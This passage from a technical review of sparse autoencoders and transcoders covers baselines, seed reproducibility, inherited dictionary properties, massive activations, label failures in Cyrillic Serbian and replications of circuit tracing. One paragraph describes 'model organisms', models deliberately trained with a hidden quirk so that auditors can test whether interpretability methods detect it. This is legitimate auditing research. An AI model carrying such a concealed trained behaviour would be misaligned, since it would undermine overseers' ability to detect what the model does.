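The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs relies on taking the best baseline for each test. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on every test. Their own significance tests also favour the trained SAEs, though many of the gaps are small. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better RAVEL scores in 20.

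The RAVEL results also need care because an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, and such an edit would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second. At the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the frozen versions had little room to do worse.

The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. The frozen-decoder version still has a trained encoder, which controls when a latent fires, and the label score depends on when it fires. The soft-frozen decoder can learn quite a lot, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that value.

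Suppose two soft-frozen dictionaries have different seeds, and one latent from each points as far towards the same feature as that limit allows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, their random parts would be almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two latents would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both latents might get good scores and sensible labels, but the feature would not count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

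Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between scores and feature recovery in synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent.

A label score measures how well a group's labels predict when its own latents fire. Two groups can therefore both report a score of 0.9 even if their latents have little in common. To show that they agree about the model, they would have to match their latents and compare the labels or, better, the effects.

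### Replies in defence of SAEs

This argument began with an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got label scores similar to those for trained models. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* said that the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the result but thought the labelling method partly explained it. One likely reason for the similar scores is that many latents in a random model respond to a single token, which makes them very easy to label.

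This reply defends SAEs but weakens the case for the label score. If trivial latents get high scores, a high score cannot show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Reproducibility does distinguish trained models from random ones, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* showed using a random-weight GPT-2.

Another possible defence is that SAEs represent concepts with groups of latents, so tests of single latents are unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tried probing with five latents at a time, and the trained SAEs still beat the best frozen version by only 3% to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that researchers label and steer latents one by one, so accepting this defence would mean giving up the main use of the method. Five latents is a small group, though, so the result is only weak evidence about larger ones.

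The most direct counter-evidence comes from matching problems, where training the dictionary matters more. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and average sparsity on such problems in formal mathematics, biomedicine and programming. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Some of the difference may arise because the random dictionary spread its activity less evenly and 11% of its latents never fired on a calibration sample. Still, the gaps were large, ranging from 0.10 to 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale for the mathematics problems.

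Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each test. Some researchers have begun to do this. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of data about the Earth's surface, includes 18 frozen-decoder runs alongside 90 ordinary ones.

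### Which results carry over

Probing and RAVEL averages are the most stable quantities across seeds, but they are the least useful for judging whether two dictionaries contain the same latents. The effects of single latents are less stable. In Li's experiments, ablating a strong match had a similar effect in 59% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The retraining experiments showed that the identity of individual latents is even less stable.

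A finding about a dictionary's average quality can therefore hold after retraining even if a finding about one of its latents does not. To test a claim about a single latent, researchers need to check whether a counterpart in another dictionary has the same effect on the model. Claims about groups of latents may be more robust, but experiments so far have mostly tested latents one at a time. Running Li's test on groups of latents in a language model would show whether claims about groups are more stable than claims about single latents.

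## What do all users of one public release inherit from it?

Everyone who downloads a dictionary inherits the choices made in training it, from its starting weights to its training text. Studies that use the same release therefore share some of their errors, and adding more such studies does not average those errors out.

### How much ten studies of one dictionary are worth

Suppose several studies estimate the same quantity μ, such as the effect of removing a concept from a model. The dictionary shifts each estimate by an amount D, and everything particular to the study, such as its prompts, shifts it by a further amount S:

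result = μ + D + S

Let D have variance σ_D² across dictionaries and S have variance σ_S² across studies. If n studies all use one dictionary, they all have the same D, so their average has variance

σ_D² + σ_S²/n

If each study uses a new dictionary, D averages out too, and the variance is (σ_D² + σ_S²)/n. More generally, the average of n studies divided equally among m dictionaries has variance σ_D²/m + σ_S²/n. The table gives the result for ten studies when σ_D² and σ_S² both equal 1.

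| Dictionaries used by the ten studies | Variance of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 |

With these illustrative numbers, extra studies on the same dictionary add little. A single study has a variance of 2, so ten studies on one dictionary are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

The shared error is also hard to notice because it shifts all ten results by the same amount, D, and so doesn't make them disagree. The results scatter around μ + D, and someone who calculates a standard error from that scatter will get about 0.32, when the real figure is 1.05.

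The size of σ_D depends on the claim. Average probing scores barely change between seeds, so σ_D is small for them. Whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept changes much more often. Some errors come from the recipe and would appear in every dictionary made with it. For example, if a recipe leaves out the first token of every text, changing the seed won't fix that.

### One seed for every layer of Gemma Scope

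The clearest known case of an inherited property is that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. To study how features persist through a model, Balagansky and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between these SAEs at adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose later learned of the shared seed from Google DeepMind's interpretability team and concluded that the positive results probably depend on it.

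If SAEs at two adjacent layers have the same size and seed, latent 500 starts with the same vector in both. The two SAEs also train on similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Many latents therefore probably end up close to the latent with the same index in the next layer's SAE.

The three-latent plane from earlier shows how this can mislead. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around the plane at both layers. With a shared seed, both SAEs might learn d_1, d_2 and d_3, which gives three perfect matches. With separate seeds, one might learn the d latents and the other the e latents, which gives no matches. The plane persists from layer to layer in both cases, but the shared seed makes it look as if three particular directions persist too.

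It is unclear how much the seed contributed. Paulo and Belrose describe the dependence as likely but did not measure it, and their evidence is a personal communication. The effect may be modest on Gemma 2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found hardly any unstable features at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, so separate seeds might have produced many of the same matches there.

One quick check, as with the PaliGemma 2 SAEs, is to count how often matched latents have the same index. With independent starting weights and 16,384 latents, this would happen in about one in 16,384 matches. A much higher rate would show that the shared starting weights had affected the trained latents, but not which matches would disappear if the starting weights were independent.

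The extra seeds that McDougall and colleagues published for Gemma Scope 2 allow a better test. They cover four non-adjacent layers of each model, but a user could match an extra-seed SAE at layer 17 of the 4B model against the ordinary SAE at layer 18. For a fair comparison, the two should have the same width and sparsity. The SAEs that cover every layer have a target of 10 or 100 active latents, while those at the four selected layers have 10, 50 or 150, so only the target of 10 appears in both sets. The technical paper does not specify which combination of width and sparsity has the extra seeds, or whether the ordinary SAEs share a seed across layers. It lists matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

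### Dictionaries with a common ancestor

One dictionary in a release can also be the starting point for another. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for Gemma 3's instruction-tuned models by fine-tuning the SAEs for the base models. This saves compute and makes the two sets easy to compare, since latent 500 of the instruction-tuned model's SAE began as latent 500 of the base model's SAE. But if the two latents are still similar after the SAE is fine-tuned, that is weak evidence that instruction tuning left the feature unchanged, because that fine-tuning may have stopped before the latent moved far.

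The cross-layer transcoders and the crosscoders (dictionaries that reconstruct activations at several layers at once) also started from single-layer dictionaries. As one crosscoder trained, the average cosine similarity between its decoder vectors and their starting values fell but remained fairly high. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed. Training may instead have settled into a solution near its starting point, as we would expect from the seed experiments. Training a crosscoder from random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

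The initialisation also removed repetition across layers. McDougall and colleagues went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent for the multi-layer dictionary, they ruled out the most similar latents at later layers. This gave better coverage of different concepts. If a multi-layer dictionary from this release represents a concept only once, at an early layer, the initialisation may therefore be part of the reason.

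For these reasons, finding a latent in both a single-layer and a multi-layer dictionary from Gemma Scope 2 is weaker evidence than finding it in two dictionaries with separate origins.

### Training text and chat models

A dictionary is unlikely to have a latent for something that its training text rarely mentions. Peng and colleagues found limited overlap between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, which suggests that this effect can be large. If a user of Qwen-Scope finds no latent for a concept, the model may not represent it, the dictionary's training run may have missed it, or the training text may not have contained it. The user cannot check the last possibility, because Qwen-Scope's training text is private.

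Public training text has limits too. FineWeb-Edu, the training text in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, consists of educational web pages rather than chats, but the SAEs still contain latents related to chat behaviour. Adding the decoder vector of one latent raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on a set of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95%. It also raised the rate on safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the effect was not limited to unsafe prompts. A random latent cut refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2.3%, which shows that the increase was specific to the chosen latent.

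Users of Qwen-Scope who study a chat model face a further mismatch, because six of its seven sets of SAEs, all but the one for Qwen3.5-27B, were trained on base models. Some evidence suggests that this matters little on average. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind work in which SAEs adapted from a base model to its chat version kept their reconstruction quality and interpretability, usually without replacing many latents.

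A dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss a feature that a study needs. Suppose chat training adds a new direction for refusing requests, and this direction accounts for 1% of the variance in the chat model's activations. A base-model dictionary that missed it completely would lose only one percentage point of variance explained, but it would lack the feature most important to a study of refusals.

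### Massive activations

Many language models produce a few enormous values in their activations, often at the first token of a text. Early MLPs write these massive activations, creating attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. The values are so large that they can dominate both an SAE's training and its evaluation scores.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures the effect using the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten models, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If its share is w, the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is

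total error = w × (error along PC1) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The error outside PC1 is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the total error, or about 33 times for GPT-2, where w is 0.97. In the most extreme case, the researchers' SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

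Massive activations also affect which latents look important. The researchers ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One might expect the opposite, since latents that fire often and strongly usually reappear more often than others.

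Suppose, for example, that the SAE has to reconstruct the vector (10, 0, 0), where the first coordinate is PC1. It can use one latent that points along PC1, at an activation of 10. It can also use two latents, (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at an activation of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another training run might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Each latent in the first pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with each latent in the second, so none of them would count as shared.

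Ablating one latent of a pair does a lot of damage because the other is no longer cancelled. In the first pair, ablation leaves (5, −8.7, 0), which has a large component that the original vector lacked. The researchers tested this explanation in four models by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The latents ranked high mainly because the reconstruction depended on this cancellation.

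TopK does not distinguish between one latent at 10 and two latents at 10 each, as long as both solutions fit within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its activations sum to 10 rather than 20. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed sparsity or reconstruction.

These SAEs were much smaller than most public ones, and each was trained on only 5 million distinct activations. The researchers also examined public dictionaries, but only for the effect on reconstruction scores. For each release, the table shows the median ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error.

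| Release | Error outside PC1 ÷ total error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, on all activations | 98.8 |

Most of the Qwen-Scope figure comes from tokens that its developers left out of training. When the researchers removed the most extreme activations, about 0.8% of the total at the early and middle layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. A user who scores Qwen-Scope on ordinary text without this filter could therefore greatly overestimate how well it reconstructs everything outside PC1. Preparation also affects the ratio for OpenAI's SAEs, which for one GPT-2 dictionary was 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 after conversion back to the original scale.

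Leaving out the first token does not always stop the first principal component (PC1) from dominating the variance. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but PC1 still accounted for 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. A rule for excluding tokens that works for one release can therefore fail for another.

It is still unclear whether the importance rankings from public dictionaries are equally unreliable. A cautious user can set aside the latents that point partly along PC1. In the researchers' own SAEs, this removed at most 4% of the live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had matches. The new rankings were also more useful for steering. The researchers chose five latents from the top 50 and tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, without affecting its choice when another noun changed. With the original ranking, this never worked on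 GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. With the new ranking, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively.

When training Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues also penalised very frequent latents so strongly that none in the residual-stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had previously found pairs of very frequent latents in the first Gemma Scope that pointed in opposite directions along PC1. Someone who looked for such latents in both releases might conclude that Gemma 3 lacks something Gemma 2 has, but the training penalty could explain the difference.

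### Labels that work better in English

Many users rely on a latent's label from Neuronpedia and never inspect the texts that activate the latent. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether labels for Gemma Scope 2 still hold when the same content appears in another language, script or wording.

The test relies on Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other without losing anything, so the script can change while the words stay the same. Karne used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, written by a Claude model and checked by native speakers, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison.

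Karne first compared which latents were active at the last token of each text in Gemma 3 27B, measuring overlap as the number of latents active for both texts divided by the number active for either. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so many latents do seem to respond to meaning.

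To test the labels, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described a topic or meaning. If such a label is right, the latent should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on those versions.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
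|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 40, for example, a latent labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. At layer 53, latents failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Karne points out that this comparison exaggerates the gap, because the selection required every latent to fire on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem. Latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin script at layer 53, but almost equally often at layer 16.

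Karne also inspected 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of these cases, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept, even partly, in only 58%. In the other 42%, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that its label didn't capture. The miss rates therefore include both latents that fail to detect a concept in Serbian and latents whose labels were incomplete from the start. Karne judged the cases alone and knew which script each latent had missed, so the split is approximate.

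The cause of the difference between scripts is also uncertain. Labels from two language models gave almost the same ratio at layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36), so the choice of labelling model is an unlikely explanation. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian is rare in training text. This could affect the language model, the dictionary or both, and finding out which would take a dictionary trained on more Serbian. The same words also take up about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic. Karne found that the extra tokens had little to do with the overlap between active latents, but did not report the same check for the label failures.

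Karne repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. The overlaps were lower (0.48 for a change of script), but the overall pattern was the same. Karne repeated the label test only on two smaller Gemma 3 models, where Cyrillic again did worse at deeper layers. Those models use dictionaries and labels from the same sources, so we can't tell from these results whether labels for other releases fail in the same way.

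The labels can also change, so two users who look up the same latent at different times may see different descriptions. Neuronpedia does not attach a version or date to the labels. For this reason, Karne downloaded them over two days in May 2026 and published the copies.

### Which models get studied

A public release also influences which models researchers study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) compares ways of making model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods find it. One model in the paper brings up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters.

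Most of the study used OLMo 2 1B, whose training data and code are public, so Szablewski and colleagues could add the quirk during the model's original preference training. This is more realistic than adding it afterwards. They tried four other interpretability methods on these models but could not include SAEs, because public SAEs exist for only a few models. They tested SAEs on versions of Gemma 3 1B instead.

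The result there was mostly negative. For each of 12 Gemma variants, the test took up to 150 latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model, and measured how many had labels related to the quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one variant scored above the level expected from noise (0.062 against 0.057). On prompts about military topics, all five submarine variants passed, but an auditor would need to know the right topic in advance.

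Szablewski and colleagues limit their conclusion to their setup, which used one dictionary of 16,384 latents, Neuronpedia's labels and a small model. With the other methods, the ranking of training techniques by how easy they made the quirk to find sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma. The SAE result may therefore be weak evidence about the OLMo models, which were the main subject of the study.

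Availability also limits which layers researchers study. Karne could test labels at only four layers of Gemma 3 27B because Neuronpedia had none for the others. Google published its fullest range of SAEs for those same four layers. Szablewski and colleagues used a single layer of the 1B model, one of the corresponding four. Both studies also used dictionaries of the same width. As more researchers make the same practical choices, a few dictionaries will supply much of the evidence about a whole family of models.

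The experiments on massive activations show how relying on one release could mislead the field. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and three Pythia models, between 5% and 11% of the 50 most important latents reappeared with a new seed. Gemma 2, which has one of the most complete public sets of dictionaries, was the exception, with 87% for the 2B version and 92% for the 9B version. Researchers who had worked only with Gemma 2 would have had good reason to trust importance rankings and little warning that the same method could fail on other models.

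## What did groups find when they repeated circuit tracing with different transcoders?

Groups that repeated circuit tracing on open models recovered several of the mechanisms Anthropic had reported, though often in a simpler or weaker form. It is less certain that a second transcoder would give the same graph. With one common kind of transcoder, most of the latents that reappeared after retraining closely matched individual neurons of the model.

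### What outsiders could repeat

Ameisen and colleagues published circuit tracing in March 2025, and a companion paper used it for ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for that model had 30 million latents. Anthropic has released neither the CLT nor the model's weights, so outsiders could not re-run the case studies. They could apply the method to other models, because Ameisen and colleagues explained how to train a CLT and prune a graph, and shared the code for displaying one.

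In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and other researchers from five organisations published a joint account of what they had built and found.

| Group | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's fellows programme | circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building graphs; per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and several Qwen3 models; CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B |
| EleutherAI | Attribute, a second graph-building library, and code for training CLTs |
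| Goodfire | Its own implementation, and CLTs for GPT-2 Small |
| Decode | Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs in a browser |
| Google DeepMind | The per-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope |

Lindsey and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. The models were much smaller than Claude, so their behaviours were often less interesting.

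Three groups wrote their graph-building code separately, so a coding mistake is unlikely to explain the findings they share. They were less independent in other ways, because all three followed the same recipe, and Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-authored the original method, also worked on circuit-tracer and wrote parts of the joint account.

### Two of Claude's mechanisms in Gemma 2 2B

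*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reproduced two of the findings on Gemma 2 2B. In one, Claude's graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained latents for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", which suggested that the model works out the state first. Gemma's graph, made with CLTs that had 2.5 million latents in total, also contained Texas latents.

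To test the role of the Texas latents, Hanna and colleagues multiplied their activations by −4. They also took latents for California from a matching prompt about Oakland and set them to ten times their original activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

The other finding is that Claude represents a concept separately from the language it is writing in. Hanna and colleagues used Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. Gemma normally continued the prompt with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they multiplied the Spanish latents by −2, Gemma continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

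These interventions are strong, because multiplying a transcoder latent by −4 makes it negative, which never happens in normal use. The results show that the latents can change the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at their usual strength. Setting them to zero would test that better. Hanna and colleagues also used CLTs for one prompt and per-layer transcoders for the other, so their examples don't show whether the two kinds of dictionary give the same explanation of the same prompt.

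### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained many variants of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared replacement scores, the share of influence in a graph that runs through latents. CLTs generally scored higher, even with equal parameter counts. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but according to the joint account, per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

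Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, reconstructed the MLPs more accurately than ordinary per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, but their graphs on GPT-2 mostly had lower replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. Influence that comes from errors does not raise the replacement score.

They also fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A group could therefore pick different transcoders depending on whether it judged them by how closely they matched the original's predictions or by replacement score.

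Pruning can also change the graph. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Two people who use the same transcoder on the same prompt can get different graphs if they prune differently, so they need to report their pruning settings.

They also need to know which activation function the transcoder uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski used two public sets of skip transcoders whose releases do not state this. For the Llama set, they worked it out by comparing TopK, which left 15% of the variance unexplained, with ReLU, which left 99%.

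A transcoder with a high replacement score may still compute its answer differently from the model. A CLT may hide some of the model's steps, as in the Copenhagen example. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence of this. In two public CLTs, the latents that wrote most of their output to later layers tended to be least like any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. They suggest that the connections across layers may not match the model's computation, but they tested only two small models.

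### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues could not trace the important steps in many graphs because error nodes carried so much of the influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski later measured how much was missing from graphs made with nine public transcoder sets, using up to 200 prompts for each set. The median replacement score ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 across the sets. Within Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, it fell from 0.62 for the 1B model to 0.49 for the 27B model, so the graphs were least complete for the largest model.

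A graph also describes only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare many graphs and work out what they have in common, still largely by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can also "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition showed latents that behave like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs, and showed no helix. One such latent might respond to a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 6. Transcoder training rewards accurate outputs and sparsity rather than geometry, so a set of these latents can give the right answers without preserving the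 shape that relates the numbers to one another.

Studying many prompts together can recover some of the lost structure. Feucht and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18, whose responses repeat with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for that layer, including two from Llama Scope, for latents that write to the same part of activation space. Each transcoder contained between 48 and 87 such latents, and these covered the same periods as the neurons.

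In the widest Llama Scope transcoder, they then removed these latents' contributions while the model did sums:

| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 latents closely aligned with a neuron | 75.2% |

The other 24 latents had no noticeable effect on their own, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as by-products of incomplete training. But in the table, removing them along with the other 63 caused a drop 45 percentage points larger than removing the 63 alone, so they may provide a backup that matters only when the main latents are gone.

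### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task that researchers had already explained in another way. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that together do this by promoting years after the input year and suppressing earlier ones.

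Goodfire trained CLTs on 100 million tokens of public web text, with 49,152 latents at each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Their best CLT had about 79 active latents per token. They then made one attribution graph, for the 1711 prompt, and selected the 16 latents with the most influence on each of the ten most likely answers.

To see what each latent does, they ran the same sentence with about 100 different input years and calculated the latent's contribution to every possible answer:

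contribution to answer t = a (d_ℓ + d_(ℓ+1) + … + d_12) · u_t

Here a is the latent's activation, the d vectors are its decoder vectors for its own layer ℓ and every later layer, and u_t is the vector the model uses to score answer t. For each latent, this gives a grid of input years against answers, which can be compared with the grids from the neuron study.

Goodfire chose the clearest examples by hand. These are six of them:

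| Latent | Input years that activate it | Answers it promotes | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 | Later years in lists of dates |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Larger numbers in a sequence, within that range |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Various numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | Under 27 | Small numbers, which is often wrong | Numbers under 31 in citations and legal texts |
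| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers | The second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons" |
| 475549 | Some years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 | Numbered lists and dates, just before a 2 |

The most influential latents promote larger numbers, so the CLT recovered part of the known mechanism. But latent 425104 promotes 62 even when the input year is 90, whereas the neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the input year. Other latents covered only a narrow range of inputs, much like the lookup-table latents for addition. The latents for parity and final digits had no clear counterpart among the neurons.

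Goodfire offers several possible explanations. Choosing latents from a single prompt may have included distractions that averaging over many prompts would remove. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose their neurons using such an average. The contribution formula considers each latent alone, while the model's answer depends on how latents combine. The formula was also designed for ordinary model components, which write one vector each, and may not suit a CLT latent, which writes several. Finally, a sparse dictionary may break the computation into different pieces.

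The choice of prompt could explain much of this result. Every latent in the table had to be active when the input year was 11, so a latent that handles only the 1770s could not have appeared. Goodfire expects that other prompts would reveal many more narrow latents. Graphs for a few other input years would test this and show whether the parity latent appears when the input is even.

Goodfire doesn't report ablating these latents, so the contributions are predictions about their effects. One could check the parity latent without a dictionary by measuring whether GPT-2 gives even answers more probability after odd years. If it does, the neuron study may have missed a minor mechanism. If it doesn't, other parts of the model may cancel the latent's effect, or the latent may be an artefact of the CLT.

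### Planning in models of different sizes

Claude's most widely discussed behaviour was planning a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated latents for "rabbit" before it began the next line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. Jacopin's replication with open CLTs, described earlier, confirmed only part of this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) instead used per-layer transcoders to compare five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

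Their definition of planning requires the model to have an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that the future word fits (backward planning). Being able to predict the future word from the model's activations is not enough.

They began with short-range cases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14B model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the graphs, latents for "accountant" activated latents that promote "an".

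Setting these planning latents to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed the task. Multiplying random latents by five did not help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other latents, so the planning latents act partly through intermediate steps. That makes it less likely that "accountant" simply happens to point in a similar direction to "an".

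Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% with a correct rhyme. At the end of the opening line, they suppressed the latents for its rhyme sound and amplified those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then ended the next line with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

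To test for backward planning, they deleted the last word of each line written under steering and had the steered model fill it in. If the model had written the line to suit the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more easily than from a line written without steering, but it did about equally well with both. The larger models did show some planning over short phrases. For example, a latent for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

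These results differ from both Jacopin's and Anthropic's. Jacopin could steer the rhyme only at or next to the end of the prompt, while Hanna and Ameisen could steer it from the end of the previous line. The models, dictionaries and steering methods all differed, so the cause is unclear.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 does not plan backward, but the transcoders may partly explain why they found no backward planning. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme latents missed a fair number of them, so the steering may have been incomplete. The transcoders are less likely to explain why planning increased with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a lower replacement score for the 14B model's transcoders (0.40) than for the 8B model's (0.49), so the graphs were less complete for the 14B model, which showed the clearest planning.

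### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

The studies above changed the model and the dictionary together. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the model fixed and compared transcoder latents with the model's neurons to find out which latents correspond to something in the model itself.

In the models they studied, neuron i multiplies two numbers:

a_i = σ(g_i) u_i, where g_i = gate_i · x and u_i = up_i · x

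Here x is the input to the MLP, gate_i and up_i are vectors of weights, and σ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to g_i for large positive ones. When the neuron is strongly active, a_i is therefore close to g_i u_i, and it changes fastest when x moves in the direction

u_i gate_i + g_i up_i

If g_i and u_i are about the same size, this is roughly the direction up_i + gate_i when the neuron's activation is positive and up_i − gate_i when it is negative. Each neuron thus acts like two latents that have different encoder directions and write along the neuron's output vector with opposite signs.

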